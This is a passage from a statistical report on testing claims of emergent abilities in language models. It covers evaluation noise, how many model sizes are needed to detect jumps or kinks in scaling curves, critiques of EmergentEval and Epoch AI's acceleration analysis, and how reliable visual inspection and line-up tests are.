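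Multi-step reasoning is a common explanation for emergence, but they prove that it cannot cause this acceleration if the success rate of each step follows the scaling law, because *F* is then the logarithm of a sum of power laws and therefore convex. A model that has several mechanisms for a task and uses whichever works best would produce a concave curve, because *F* would follow the lowest of several straight lines, with a kink wherever one mechanism overtakes another. A blend of two mechanisms fitted the scores better than a single line, but this is weak evidence for the blend because it has four constants instead of two.

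Lucky guesses can also make *F* concave, because they keep small models' success rates from falling below a minimum. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, since small models guessed these about as often as large ones did. They describe no such filter for the eight pattern tasks. They concede that PassUntil works only where random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests. They also concede that their models are small and that they could fit the accelerating curves but not predict them. Each pattern task also had only 20 questions, so one or two easy ones could dominate the average however many answers the researchers sampled.

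### Item noise and run-to-run variance

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether items or training runs contribute more noise, but they varied different things. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of items is the dominant source of noise. However, it tested seeds by running one trained model three times, with settings that make the model give its most probable answer, so little variation in the scores was to be expected. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated the training with different seeds and found about twice as much variation from training as from the choice of items.

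Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured both for ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. They note that the standard deviation across seeds is generally well below the 95% interval for items. But half the width of such an interval is about two standard errors. Compared with one standard error, the variation across seeds is larger on five of their 14 benchmarks, all with at least 3,600 items. Six of the 14 are shown here:

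| Benchmark | Items | Average accuracy | Standard error from items (points) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Most developers can't afford ten training runs, but the final checkpoints of one run can give a rough idea of the variation between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more across these runs also varied more across the last few checkpoints of a single run (*R*² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). On ARC-Challenge,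 a set of science questions, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints. However, checkpoints from one run can't reveal a second cluster of runs.

Prompts and automated graders can add further noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

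Leaving those extra sources aside, suppose the true accuracies of runs at one size have average *p* and variance τ². A single run's score then varies both because of its items and because of its seed:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{m}+\tau^2$$

More items shrink only the first term. For an average accuracy of 50%, the typical error of one run's score is:

| Items | τ = 1 point | τ = 3 points |
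|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

The two terms are equal when *m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/τ². This gives 2,500 items if τ is 1 point and about 280 if τ is 3 points. If runs split evenly between clusters at 5% and 30%, τ is 12.5 points and the terms are equal at about nine items. Almost all the remaining error then comes from having only one run.

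## How many models are needed

Reducing the error from differences between training runs requires more models, not more evaluation items. Let *s* be the residual spread, the typical distance between a model's score and the true curve, whatever the cause. The number of models a test needs depends mostly on the height of the jump relative to *s*.

### A jump at a known scale

The easiest case is a curve that is flat, jumps by δ at a scale chosen in advance, and is flat again. Suppose half of the *n* models lie on each side. The average of *n*/2 independent scores has variance 2*s*²/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has variance 4*s*²/*n*:

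$$SE_{\text{flat}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

Most scaling curves rise even without a jump. The models above the break are also larger, so an ordinary upward trend could account for some of the difference between the two halves. With evenly spaced sizes on a logarithmic axis, the correlation between a model's position on the axis and its side of the break is 0.87. A straight line can therefore account for 0.87², or three quarters, of the variation in a step. Only the remaining quarter helps to estimate the jump, so the variance is four times as large and the standard error doubles:

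$$SE_{\text{trend}}=\frac{4s}{\sqrt n}$$

For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the jump must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors high. Setting δ = 2.8 × 4*s*/√*n* gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{11.2\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A jump four times the residual spread needs about 8 models, and one twice the spread needs about 31. Letting the two sides have different slopes doesn't raise these figures when the break is in the middle. Letting each side curve does, because a bend close to the break can look like part of the jump. With a separate quadratic on each side, the test needs nine times as many models as in the flat case:

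| Curve on each side of the break | Standard error of the jump | Models if δ = 4*s* | Models if δ = 2*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2*s*/√*n* | 2 | 8 |
| Straight line | 4*s*/√*n* | 8 | 31 |
| Quadratic | 6*s*/√*n* | 18 | 71 |

Education researchers face this problem when they study schools that give extra help to pupils who score below a cutoff. In a regression discontinuity design, they estimate the effect of the help from the jump in later results at the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), from IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, derives the same factor of four for evenly spread scores. It warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the analyst uses the right formula for the trend.

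Avoiding that assumption requires a much larger sample. Mathematica's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* reanalysed four published studies and found that such a design needs 9 to 17 times as many schools or pupils as a randomised trial. The main reason was that analysts used only observations near the cutoff, where a simple trend is more believable. If the same multiples applied to language models, detecting a jump of twice the spread would require 71 to 133 models.

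### Small samples and unknown locations

The formula treats *s* as known, but researchers usually estimate it from the same few scores. With eight models, a common slope and a jump, five degrees of freedom remain for estimating *s*, and the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors. Power for a jump of 4*s* is then about 60% instead of 80%. Searching for the jump's location lowers power further. With a Bonferroni correction for three possible splits, the chance of detecting the jump at its true location is about 35%.

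| Method, with a straight-line trend | Models if δ = 4*s* | Models if δ = 2*s* |
|---|---|---|
| Known location, known *s* | 8 | 31 |
| Known location, estimated *s* | 11 | 34 |
| Bonferroni search, estimated *s* | 19 | 78 |

The last row assumes a search over every split with at least three models on each side. With 78 models there are 73 such splits, and a Bonferroni correction for that many is much too strict. A bootstrap threshold would require fewer models, but still more than a test at a known location.

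The eight scores of 4, 6, 5, 9, 28, 31, 30 and 35% passed the corrected test because their jump is unusually large relative to the residual spread. The two fitted lines are 18 points apart at the break, which is 11 times the spread of 1.6 points. With eight models, a test that assumes a common slope and searches over three splits has 80% power only for jumps of at least 6.7 times the spread.

Whether a real jump is that large depends on the noise. On 1,000 items with accuracy near 50%, a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point gives a residual spread of about 1.9 points, so a 10-point jump is five times the spread. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, the spread is 3.4 points and the jump is only three times the spread. The basic formula gives about 5 models in the first case and 15 in the second, before any correction.

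Repeated runs can replace some of the extra model sizes. If seeds are the main source of noise, four runs at each of eight sizes estimate a central jump about as precisely as single runs at 32 sizes. Repeated runs also let you estimate the noise without fitting a curve, because runs of the same size differ only by chance. But only more sizes can narrow the gaps between neighbouring models.

Total compute grows more slowly than the number of models if the added models are small. Suppose models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and all trained on the same amount of text. Training eight models takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the largest alone, and training 31 takes about 4.7 times as much. Nearly four times as many models therefore take only three times the compute. However, the largest models use most of the compute, and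 many claimed breaks are at those sizes.

### Uneven spacing and breaks near the end

The factor of four assumes even spacing. IES gives a factor of 2.75 if the observations follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, and up to 5.37 if they form two clusters away from it. For a jump of twice the spread, these factors require about 22 and 42 models. Two clusters are a bad design because, with few models between them, a jump and a steady trend predict similar scores. If the models came in only two sizes, no number of them could distinguish a jump from a steady trend.

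A bell curve of model sizes helps only if the researcher already knows roughly where the break is, so it makes sense to look for a break in one model family first, then train a second family with most of its sizes near the suspected location.

For an off-centre break, the answer depends on whether the slope may change. The IES factor falls to 2.97 when a third of the observations are on one side, 2.29 with a quarter and 1.35 with a tenth. These figures compare a design with a trend to one without a trend that has the same split. An uneven split is less precise to begin with, because one side has few models. The table combines both effects for a jump of twice the spread:

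| Share of models on the smaller side | Models needed, same slope on both sides | Models needed, separate slopes |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 31 | 31 |
| One third | 26 | 35 |
| One quarter | 24 | 42 |
| One tenth | 30 | 87 |

If the slope is the same on both sides, an off-centre break can be slightly easier to detect, because the longer side gives a good estimate of the trend. Emergence claims rarely fit that assumption, because they usually describe a curve that is flat before the break and climbs after it. A test that allows separate slopes has to estimate the shorter side's line from the few models on that side, and the number of models needed nearly triples when only a tenth of them are on that side.

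GPT-3 is an extreme case because only one of its eight models lies above a break between 13 and 175 billion parameters. With a common slope, the estimated jump is the distance between that model's score and a line through the other seven, extended by a factor of 13 in model size. The standard error is about 1.6*s*, not much more than the 1.45*s* for a central break among eight evenly spaced models, but this figure is valid only if the line stays straight across the gap, which is the point in dispute. With separate slopes, the jump can't be estimated.

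### EmergentEval

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, tried to replace visual inspection with a numerical rule. They tested CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, at 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. They used three tasks with 100 items each: fixing bugs in Java code, translating Java into C#, and describing a code change in English.

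Their method, EmergentEval, fits a straight line to the four scores against the number of parameters, not its logarithm. It then calculates either the root-mean-square error or the mean absolute error of the fit. If the error is above 0.10, where a perfect score is 1, the method classifies the ability as emergent. O'Brien and colleagues chose this cutoff before testing by making up smooth and emergent curves and finding a value that roughly separated them. They found no positive emergence on any task.

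Fixing the cutoff in advance was good practice, but the cutoff is so high that the method would miss most jumps. If the three smaller models score zero and the largest scores *h*, the best-fitting line predicts −0.15*h*, 0.01*h*, 0.24*h* and 0.91*h*. The root-mean-square error is 0.147*h* and the mean absolute error is 0.120*h*. The method therefore detects emergence only if the largest model scores at least 68% on the first measure or 83% on the second. It would classify a rise from 0 to 60% between two neighbouring sizes as linear growth.

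The linear axis is mostly responsible. It puts the largest model far to the right of the other three, so the line passes close to its score whatever that score is. On a logarithmic axis, or with the rise one size earlier, much smaller jumps would exceed the cutoff:

| Scores, smallest to largest model | Axis | Lowest *h* flagged, root-mean-square error | Lowest *h* flagged, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
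| 0, 0, 0, *h* | Parameters | 68% | 83% |
| 0, 0, *h*, *h* | Parameters | 33% | 39% |
| 0, 0, 0, *h* | Logarithm of parameters | 31% | 33% |

The method could not have found emergence in the translation scores, even if they had formed a perfect step, because they were all too low. They were below 0.2 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer. Four numbers between 0 and 0.2 can't have a root-mean-square distance of more than 0.1 from their average. The best line never fits worse than the average, so its error can't exceed 0.1 either.

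O'Brien and colleagues compare their error measure to a p-value and the cutoff to a significance level. But a p-value depends on the amount of noise, while an average error of 0.05 leads to the same conclusion with 100 items as with 10,000. If the three smaller models solved none of their 300 combined attempts and the largest solved 3 of 100, an exact test of equal accuracy would give *p* = 0.015. This would show only that the largest model is better, which is a much weaker finding than a break, but the gap between 3 correct answers and 68 shows how insensitive the cutoff is.

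The paper also makes two errors in describing its method. In a worked example with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, it gives the line's slope as 0.007 per billion parameters. The correct slope is 0.0007, which makes the mean absolute error 0.0012, not 0.032 as stated. The results table lists 0.0012 for a bug-fixing test, so the mistake seems to affect only the example. The printed formula for the root-mean-square error also divides by the number of models outside the square root instead of inside it. Under that formula, a rise from 0 to 100% at the largest size would give only 0.07. The values in the table match the standard formula.

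The only two values above the cutoff came from a drop in performance. They were root-mean-square errors of 0.104 for BLEU and 0.115 for CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares code structure, on altered versions of the bug-fixing items with one of three prompts. The largest model had started its answers with a one-line comment, and the test software read only the first line. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly treat this as a formatting problem rather than a lost ability.

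They also acknowledge that four model sizes give only a limited view of the curve, and that earlier reports of emergence mostly involved larger ones. They still conclude that their result supports the view that emergence may be an illusion, but a test with so little power provides almost no evidence for that.

Better statistics could not have fixed the design. A line plus a jump has three coefficients, so four models leave only one degree of freedom, which raises the significance threshold to 12.7 standard errors. To be detected with 80% power, a jump at a known central location would have to be about 36 times the residual standard deviation. When accuracy is near 50%, sampling 100 items alone produces a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the jump would have to be 180 points. Calculating the item noise from the number of items, instead of estimating it from the residuals, would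 help, but the analysis would still have to assume a value for the variation between runs.

### Detecting a doubled rate of progress

Simulation can show how a method performs before anyone applies it to real data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used simulation to test a method for detecting a break in the rate of AI progress over time. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. Their scoring method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is a sigmoid of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this scoring method.

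A change in the rate of progress is a kink, which is harder to detect than a jump. Suppose a kink in the middle of an evenly spaced series eventually lifts the last model δ above the old trend. The models just after the kink are hardly above the trend at all, so the test needs three times as many models as for a jump of height δ:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{19.4\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 24 models if the final lift is four times the spread and 94 if it is twice the spread, again assuming the location is known.

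Ho and colleagues simulated a steady rise in capability that suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, with normally distributed noise of 0.05 capability units. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, which become harder at a constant rate. The simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95% because they are poor measures of a model's capability. They then estimated capability scores from the simulated benchmark results, focused on the leading models, and fitted a line with one kink at an unknown date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the kink divided by the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

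With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did (a quarter of them according to the main text, a tenth according to an appendix). The size of the acceleration made little difference.

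The method also reported accelerations that were not there. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, it did so 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, it would be about 2.6 times as likely to report one when progress had accelerated as when it had not (1/0.38). Epoch AI's summary of the paper says that the method can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months, but does not give the false-positive rate.

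Much of this is due to the threshold, which applies to the ratio of two estimated slopes regardless of how uncertain they are. When the search puts the kink near the end of the series, the second slope depends on only a few models, and two or three scores that are high by chance can double it. A better threshold would be the ratio exceeded in only 5% of simulated series with constant progress. Detection would then take longer than two to three months, but a positive result would be much stronger evidence. Anyone who repeats the test each month also needs to correct for the added chance of a false positive. Ho and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc and recommend using it only to identify possible accelerations for further study. They suggest other methods designed for repeated testing.

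On the real data, the best-fitting kink was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the kink and 0.689 afterwards. Ho and colleagues report this as a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. If the simulations are realistic, ratios close to 2 are also common when progress is constant. By itself, the April 2024 kink is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration.

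Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted the trend to only 17 of its 149 models, those that had set a record on release. The best-fitting kink was on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 index points per year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

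Epoch AI compared the kinked line with a straight one using BIC and AIC, which lacks AICc's small-sample correction. AIC was 5.2 points lower for the kinked line. With the correction, which matters for 17 observations, the difference shrinks to about 1.6. An ordinary F test for a kink at the selected date would give *p* = 0.007, but Epoch AI had searched 5,000 candidate dates, so the correct p-value is higher.

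Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record-setting models 2,000 times and found that AIC favored the kink in 90% of the samples. The resamples come from data that already contain the apparent kink, so the 90% figure does not measure how often the method would find a kink in a straight trend. Each resample includes only about 11 different models on average, but AIC counts all 17 points as separate observations. Resampling from the fitted straight line, as in the bootstrap for the sup-F test, would have given a p-value.

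Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's later comparison of prediction errors also supported an acceleration, so the evidence no longer comes from this test alone. But the number of models is still small. In September 2026, Epoch AI based its separate trends on 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others, although its index covered many more.

### Related models and checkpoints

The formulas for *n* assume independent errors. Models in one family share a training recipe, so if one scores above the general trend, the others probably do too. Suppose each family has *m* models and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. For estimating an average level, *n* models then carry as much information as

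$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Forty models from five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about nine. Even with endless models per family, the effective number could not exceed ten, because each family would count as at most 1/*r* = 2 models.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, account for the dependence between models in the same family. In their statistical model, each family has hidden abilities that raise or lower the scores of all its members, and size and training data explain the differences within the family. They prove that, with a fixed number of models per family, the errors in the estimated scaling law shrink with the square root of the number of families. Their data contain 285 models from 170 families, but the number of independent families may be lower because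 they treat a fine-tuned model as a different family from the model it came from.

For a break, the cost of this dependence depends on the claim. If a family's shared advantage adds the same amount to every score, it cancels out when a researcher compares larger and smaller members of that family. Training more sizes therefore does help to show whether this one family has a jump. It helps much less with a claim about language models in general, because families may differ in the height of the jump. If δ varies between families with standard deviation σ_δ, the average estimate from *K* families has variance

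$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\delta)=\frac{\sigma_\delta^2+SE^2}{K}$$

where *SE* is the standard error within each family. More models per family reduce only *SE*. If jumps vary by 10 points between families, a perfectly measured jump in one family still has a standard error of 10 points as an estimate of the general average. Four families with a standard error of 5 points each would reduce it to 5.6. The 170 families would not help much here, as they average only 1.7 models each and a jump can't be seen in one or two sizes.

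The problem is worse for checkpoints of a single run, because neighbouring checkpoints are correlated and all of them share one seed. Even if each of *R* runs has enough checkpoints for other noise to average out, the variance of the overall average is still τ²/*R*, where τ is the standard deviation between runs. Du and colleagues used three runs, with roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints each, to find a threshold in pretraining loss. If τ were 3 points, the average over all of these checkpoints would still have a standard error of 1.7 points, and only more runs could reduce it.

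Frequent checkpoints are still useful for measuring the shape of one run's learning curve. They can show that the model improved suddenly at a particular step, provided the test allows for correlated errors. To find out whether other runs improve at the same step or loss, a researcher should estimate the breakpoint separately in each run and treat each estimate as one observation. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average breakpoint extends 2.5 standard deviations of those estimates on either side of their mean.

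## Why most published claims rest on visual inspection

Few researchers who claim or dispute emergence have had enough models for the tests described so far, and most seem to have judged their curves by looking at them. O'Brien and colleagues write that most studies rely on visual inspection, but they cite only Wei and colleagues for this and give no count. Nobody seems to have counted systematically. A good place to start would be the papers that Berti and colleagues collected for their survey by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" and "Large Language model".

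### How six studies judged their curves

The studies in the table are well known or recent, not a random sample. The newest, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges to score how well 49 language models hold emotionally supportive conversations.

| Study | Model sizes | Test items | Models per size | How the researchers judged the shape |
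|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 3 to 13 per family | Varied, 32 on one task | 1 | By eye |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | Not stated | 1 | By eye |
| Du and colleagues | 3 | 12 datasets | 1 | Plots and correlations |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 4 | 100 per task | 1 | Fixed cutoff for the error of a straight line |
| Lourie and colleagues | Not stated | 46 tasks | Not stated | Apparently by eye |
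| Huang and colleagues | 3 in the only fitted curve | 30 conversations per topic | 1 | Difference between neighbouring models |

None of the six tested a break against a smooth curve and reported a p-value. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a sup-F test, but on progress over time rather than over scale.

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Two of them assigned the labels together and agreed on every task they called emergent. Forty tasks fit none of their categories, some because they had too few items. One logic task they called emergent has only 32 items, so the 95% interval for a model scoring 50% runs from about 33% to 67%. They also called Emoji Movie emergent because every model before PaLM scored near random. Hu and colleagues later predicted their own largest model's success rate on that task from smaller models.

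Wei and colleagues also plotted loss for six of the emergent tasks. Loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, and on three tasks they saw an "elbow" in the loss where accuracy began to rise sharply. An elbow is a kink, which they could have tested for, but they identified it by eye from the plot.

Lourie and colleagues sort 46 tasks into six shapes. They call a curve predictable if it closely fits a straight line after a transformation of the loss, and breakthrough if a sigmoid describes it better. They give no cutoff for a close fit and report no comparison between the two formulas, so they probably sorted by eye. Where they draw the boundary affects their main result, since moving five more tasks to the predictable side would raise the predictable share from 39% to 50%. The range of models also affects the result. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, shows no trend in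 one collection of models, which they attribute to a narrow range of losses. A trend is easier to see in a collection with a wider range.

In their methods section, Huang and colleagues planned three formal tests: a BNSL fit, PELT and a search for an elbow in a smooth curve. An ability counted as strongly emergent only if all three were significant at the 0.01 level. Before scoring the models, they also wrote down the hypothesis that one skill, matching the user's emotional tone, would improve smoothly with model size. They then declared this hypothesis "definitively falsified" in all four model families they checked, but they report none of the three tests in the appendix where they make this claim.

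Their evidence is Cliff's delta, which they calculated for neighbouring models. It is the probability that a random score from the larger model beats a random score from the smaller one, minus the probability of the reverse. The largest values in the four families were 0.53, 0.61, 0.91 and 0.91, all above their threshold of 0.5. But Cliff's delta measures how far apart two models' scores are, not the shape of the curve. Suppose three models at equal steps of scale average 6, 7 and 8 points out of 10, and each model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The averages lie on a straight line, yet delta is 0.52 at both steps, so both would count as emergence under this rule.

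Huang and colleagues fitted only a straight line on logarithmic axes, using three sizes of the open Qwen3.5 family (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters). Its *R*² was between 0.76 and 0.86 for most skills, which they took as a sign that jumps dominate over smooth growth. With three points, *R*² has to exceed 0.99 before even the slope is significant at the 0.05 level. Noise around a smooth trend would often produce fits this loose, so their criterion would have rejected many smooth curves too. They acknowledge that a BNSL needs at least five sizes and plan to add two, but AICc requires nine for a BNSL with one break. They did follow good practice by recording their hypothesis in advance and reporting that it failed.

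A more cautious verdict is possible even with few model sizes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) uses six sizes and a decision rule fixed in advance to examine whether the point in training at which internal representations develop shifts with model size. The estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% interval of −0.60 to 0.87. Under the rule this counted as "indeterminate", and the paper claims no scaling law.

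### Possible reasons

Wei and colleagues are unusual in giving a reason for judging by eye. They call their definition "potentially subjective" because it depends on what counts as near random, and they argue that any numerical rule would contain the same subjective choices. This is true, but a rule would at least treat all 210 tasks alike, and other researchers could apply it to new ones. And agreement between two people who worked together doesn't show how often another pair would disagree with them. Their paper is a survey, though, and its stated aim was to discuss examples rather than to establish that an ability requires a particular scale.

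The list of abilities compiled by Wei and colleagues shows the shortage of model sizes. It gives the scale at which each of 22 individual abilities appears, and 19 of these come from model families whose sizes are also listed. Eleven of the 19 appear only in the largest model of the family. A sup-F test needs three sizes on each side of the threshold, and none of the 19 has that many listed. Even LaMDA, a Google family with 13 sizes, has only two at or above the 68 billion parameters where several abilities appear. There are probably so few sizes above the threshold because researchers tend to notice an ability when the newest and largest model shows it first.

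The shortage of model sizes may have led researchers to skip tests, but this is an inference. O'Brien and colleagues instead built their numerical rule because they considered visual inspection inadequate with so few sizes.

Researchers who see a striking rise in a few points may also skip formal tests because the result would probably be insignificant, though none of the six studies gives this as a reason. Fitting a straight line and a jump at a known location to five evenly spaced models leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The jump then has to be about ten times the residual spread for the test to have 80% power.

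The compute required is a good explanation for the lack of repeated training runs at the largest sizes. PaLM's largest version took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Wei and colleagues say it would take too much compute to test every difference between PaLM and earlier models. But by the figures they list, training all seven smaller GPT-3 models a second time would have taken only 14% as much compute as training the largest one once. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues report that a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU. At that size, the 256 combinations of settings they needed for an accurate scaling law would take at most 11 days on a single GPU. Compute also can't explain why researchers run no test on scores they already have, since that takes minutes on a laptop.

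Without item-level results (a record of which questions each model got right), outsiders can't correct for related items, compare two models on the same items or switch to a continuous score. They can also overlook errors in the benchmark. Lourie and colleagues left out one task because the software behind the earlier study had shipped with wrong answers for it. But a basic test for a break needs only each model's accuracy and the number of items, which papers often report. The scores that Lourie and colleagues sorted were public, so lack of access doesn't explain why they didn't use a formal rule.

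The lack of an agreed standard is easier to document. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes studies that call abilities such as analogical and legal reasoning emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for them. Such a claim is not about the shape of a curve, so no test for a break could confirm or refute it. Critics of emergence have not set a standard either. *Emergence* (2025) quotes Schaeffer and colleagues' statement that the abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics". For GPT-3's arithmetic, they got better statistics by using larger test sets, but they still judged the resulting curves from plots. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still illustrated both the claim of emergence and the objection to it with published figures.

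The missing standard probably explains more of the reliance on visual inspection than the other factors do, because it applies whether a model family has many sizes or few, and whether its scores are public or private. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have asked the researchers.

### How well people see breaks in graphs

Relying on visual inspection would be less of a problem if people were good at spotting discontinuities by eye. The best evidence on how well they do comes from economics, where researchers often use graphs to show a jump at a policy cutoff, as in regression discontinuity designs in education. Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, measured how often people see a jump when there is one and when there isn't.

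They randomly chose 11 published papers from a list of 110 and built a simulator from each paper's data, with the same number of observations and a similar curve and amount of noise. They could then add a jump of any height at the cutoff, or none. The heights they used ranged from 0.19 to 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in individual observations. As is usual in economics, the graphs divided the horizontal axis into bins and showed the average of each bin as a dot.

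Each participant saw 11 graphs, two of them without a jump, and said whether there was a jump at the cutoff. They were told that all, some or none of the graphs might have one. Most participants were students, university staff or local residents, and up to 88 people saw each style of graph. They watched a short tutorial first and could bet on their answers. A separate group of 143 experts, mainly economists, did a similar task.

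With small bins, the non-experts reported a jump in about 5% of the graphs that had none, the same rate as a conventional test at the 0.05 threshold. The experts' rate was just under 8%. Korting and colleagues also ran three standard econometric tests on the data behind the experts' graphs. All three fit straight lines close to the cutoff but differ in how they handle the error that arises if the true curve bends there. The first makes no correction for this error, the second estimates and subtracts it, and the third allows for the largest error possible given a limit on how sharply the curve can bend.

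| Method | False positives | Missed jumps, compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, small bins | Just under 8% | – |
| Imbens and Kalyanaraman | 22.6% | Fewer |
| Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik | About 12.5% | Fewer, by 15 to 20 points for medium jumps |
| Armstrong and Kolesár | About 6% | About the same |

The second test's false-positive rate fell to 7.0% in a larger simulation, so part of its disadvantage was bad luck with these datasets. After Korting and colleagues made the first two tests stricter to match the experts' false-positive rate, both tests missed fewer medium-sized jumps than the experts did. The experts were therefore about as good as the best-calibrated test but not better than all the tests. They were worse at estimating the size of a jump, and the simplest of the three methods had a smaller typical error than theirs on data from all 11 simulators.

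People and tests made largely unrelated mistakes when there was no jump. The false-positive rate fell to 2.6% when a break was counted only if both an expert and the first test found one, and this combination missed about as many jumps as the third test alone. This supports using a plot together with a test, which takes almost no extra effort.

The design of the graph made a large difference. With large bins, and so fewer dots, non-experts saw a jump in 20% to 25% of the graphs that had none, though they missed fewer real jumps. Fitted lines on each side of the cutoff had an inconsistent effect. With these lines and small bins, the false-positive rate was 17.5% in one round of the experiment and 5.2% in another. Doubling the range of the vertical axis, which makes the data look flatter, had little effect.

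Scaling curves differ from these graphs in several ways, most of which make visual inspection less reliable. Korting and colleagues expected every reasonable person to see their largest jump, which was 1.5 times the noise. In a scaling curve with one model per dot and a straight-line trend, detecting a jump of 1.5 times the residual spread with 80% power would take about 56 models, even if the jump were at a known scale. Viewers of the economics graphs had far more data than five or eight model sizes provide, including data close to the cutoff on both sides. A plot with five dots looks more like the large-bin graphs, so their higher false-positive rate may be the better guide, though nobody has shown that it carries over to scaling curves.

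The participants also knew where to look, whereas someone reading a scaling curve has to search for the break and may have picked the curve from hundreds of tasks because it looked abrupt. The result for axes doesn't settle the arguments over emergence either, because Korting and colleagues never changed the horizontal axis or switched the vertical axis from linear to logarithmic, the change that Berti and colleagues object to in the GPT-3 plots.

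### The line-up protocol

Visual inspection can become a test with a known false-positive rate. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains the line-up protocol, in which the researcher hides the plot of the real data among plots of data simulated under the null hypothesis. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is just one more draw from the same process, so with 20 plots the viewer has a 5% chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05.

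More viewers can provide stronger evidence. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 people picked the real plot from 20. Guessing would produce an average of 3.6 correct picks, and would produce 12 or more in only about two of every ten thousand line-ups. But that calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently. If they all see the same 20 plots and agree on what looks odd, they will all pick the same plot, which has a 5% chance of being the real one even under the null hypothesis. Then 72 viewers provide no more evidence than one. Giving each viewer new simulated plots helps. If ten viewers who agree on what looks odd each see 19 new ones and all pick the real plot, it looked odder than all 190 simulated plots, and the p-value is 1/191.

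For a claim of emergence, a line-up could work as follows:

1. Choose the steepest smooth rise that should still count as gradual, and fit the best sigmoid within that limit to the real scores.
2. Simulate 19 sets of scores from the sigmoid at the same model sizes, with the same number of test items and a realistic amount of variation between training runs.
3. Draw all 20 plots in the same style and put them in random order.
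4. Ask people who don't know the published curve which plot shows the most sudden rise.

The real data has to be plotted in the same style as the data it is compared with. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that plotting the real data in a different colour makes it look different regardless of its shape, so viewers can no longer test whether there is a difference. Famous curves, such as GPT-3's addition scores, are also a problem because many researchers would recognise them.

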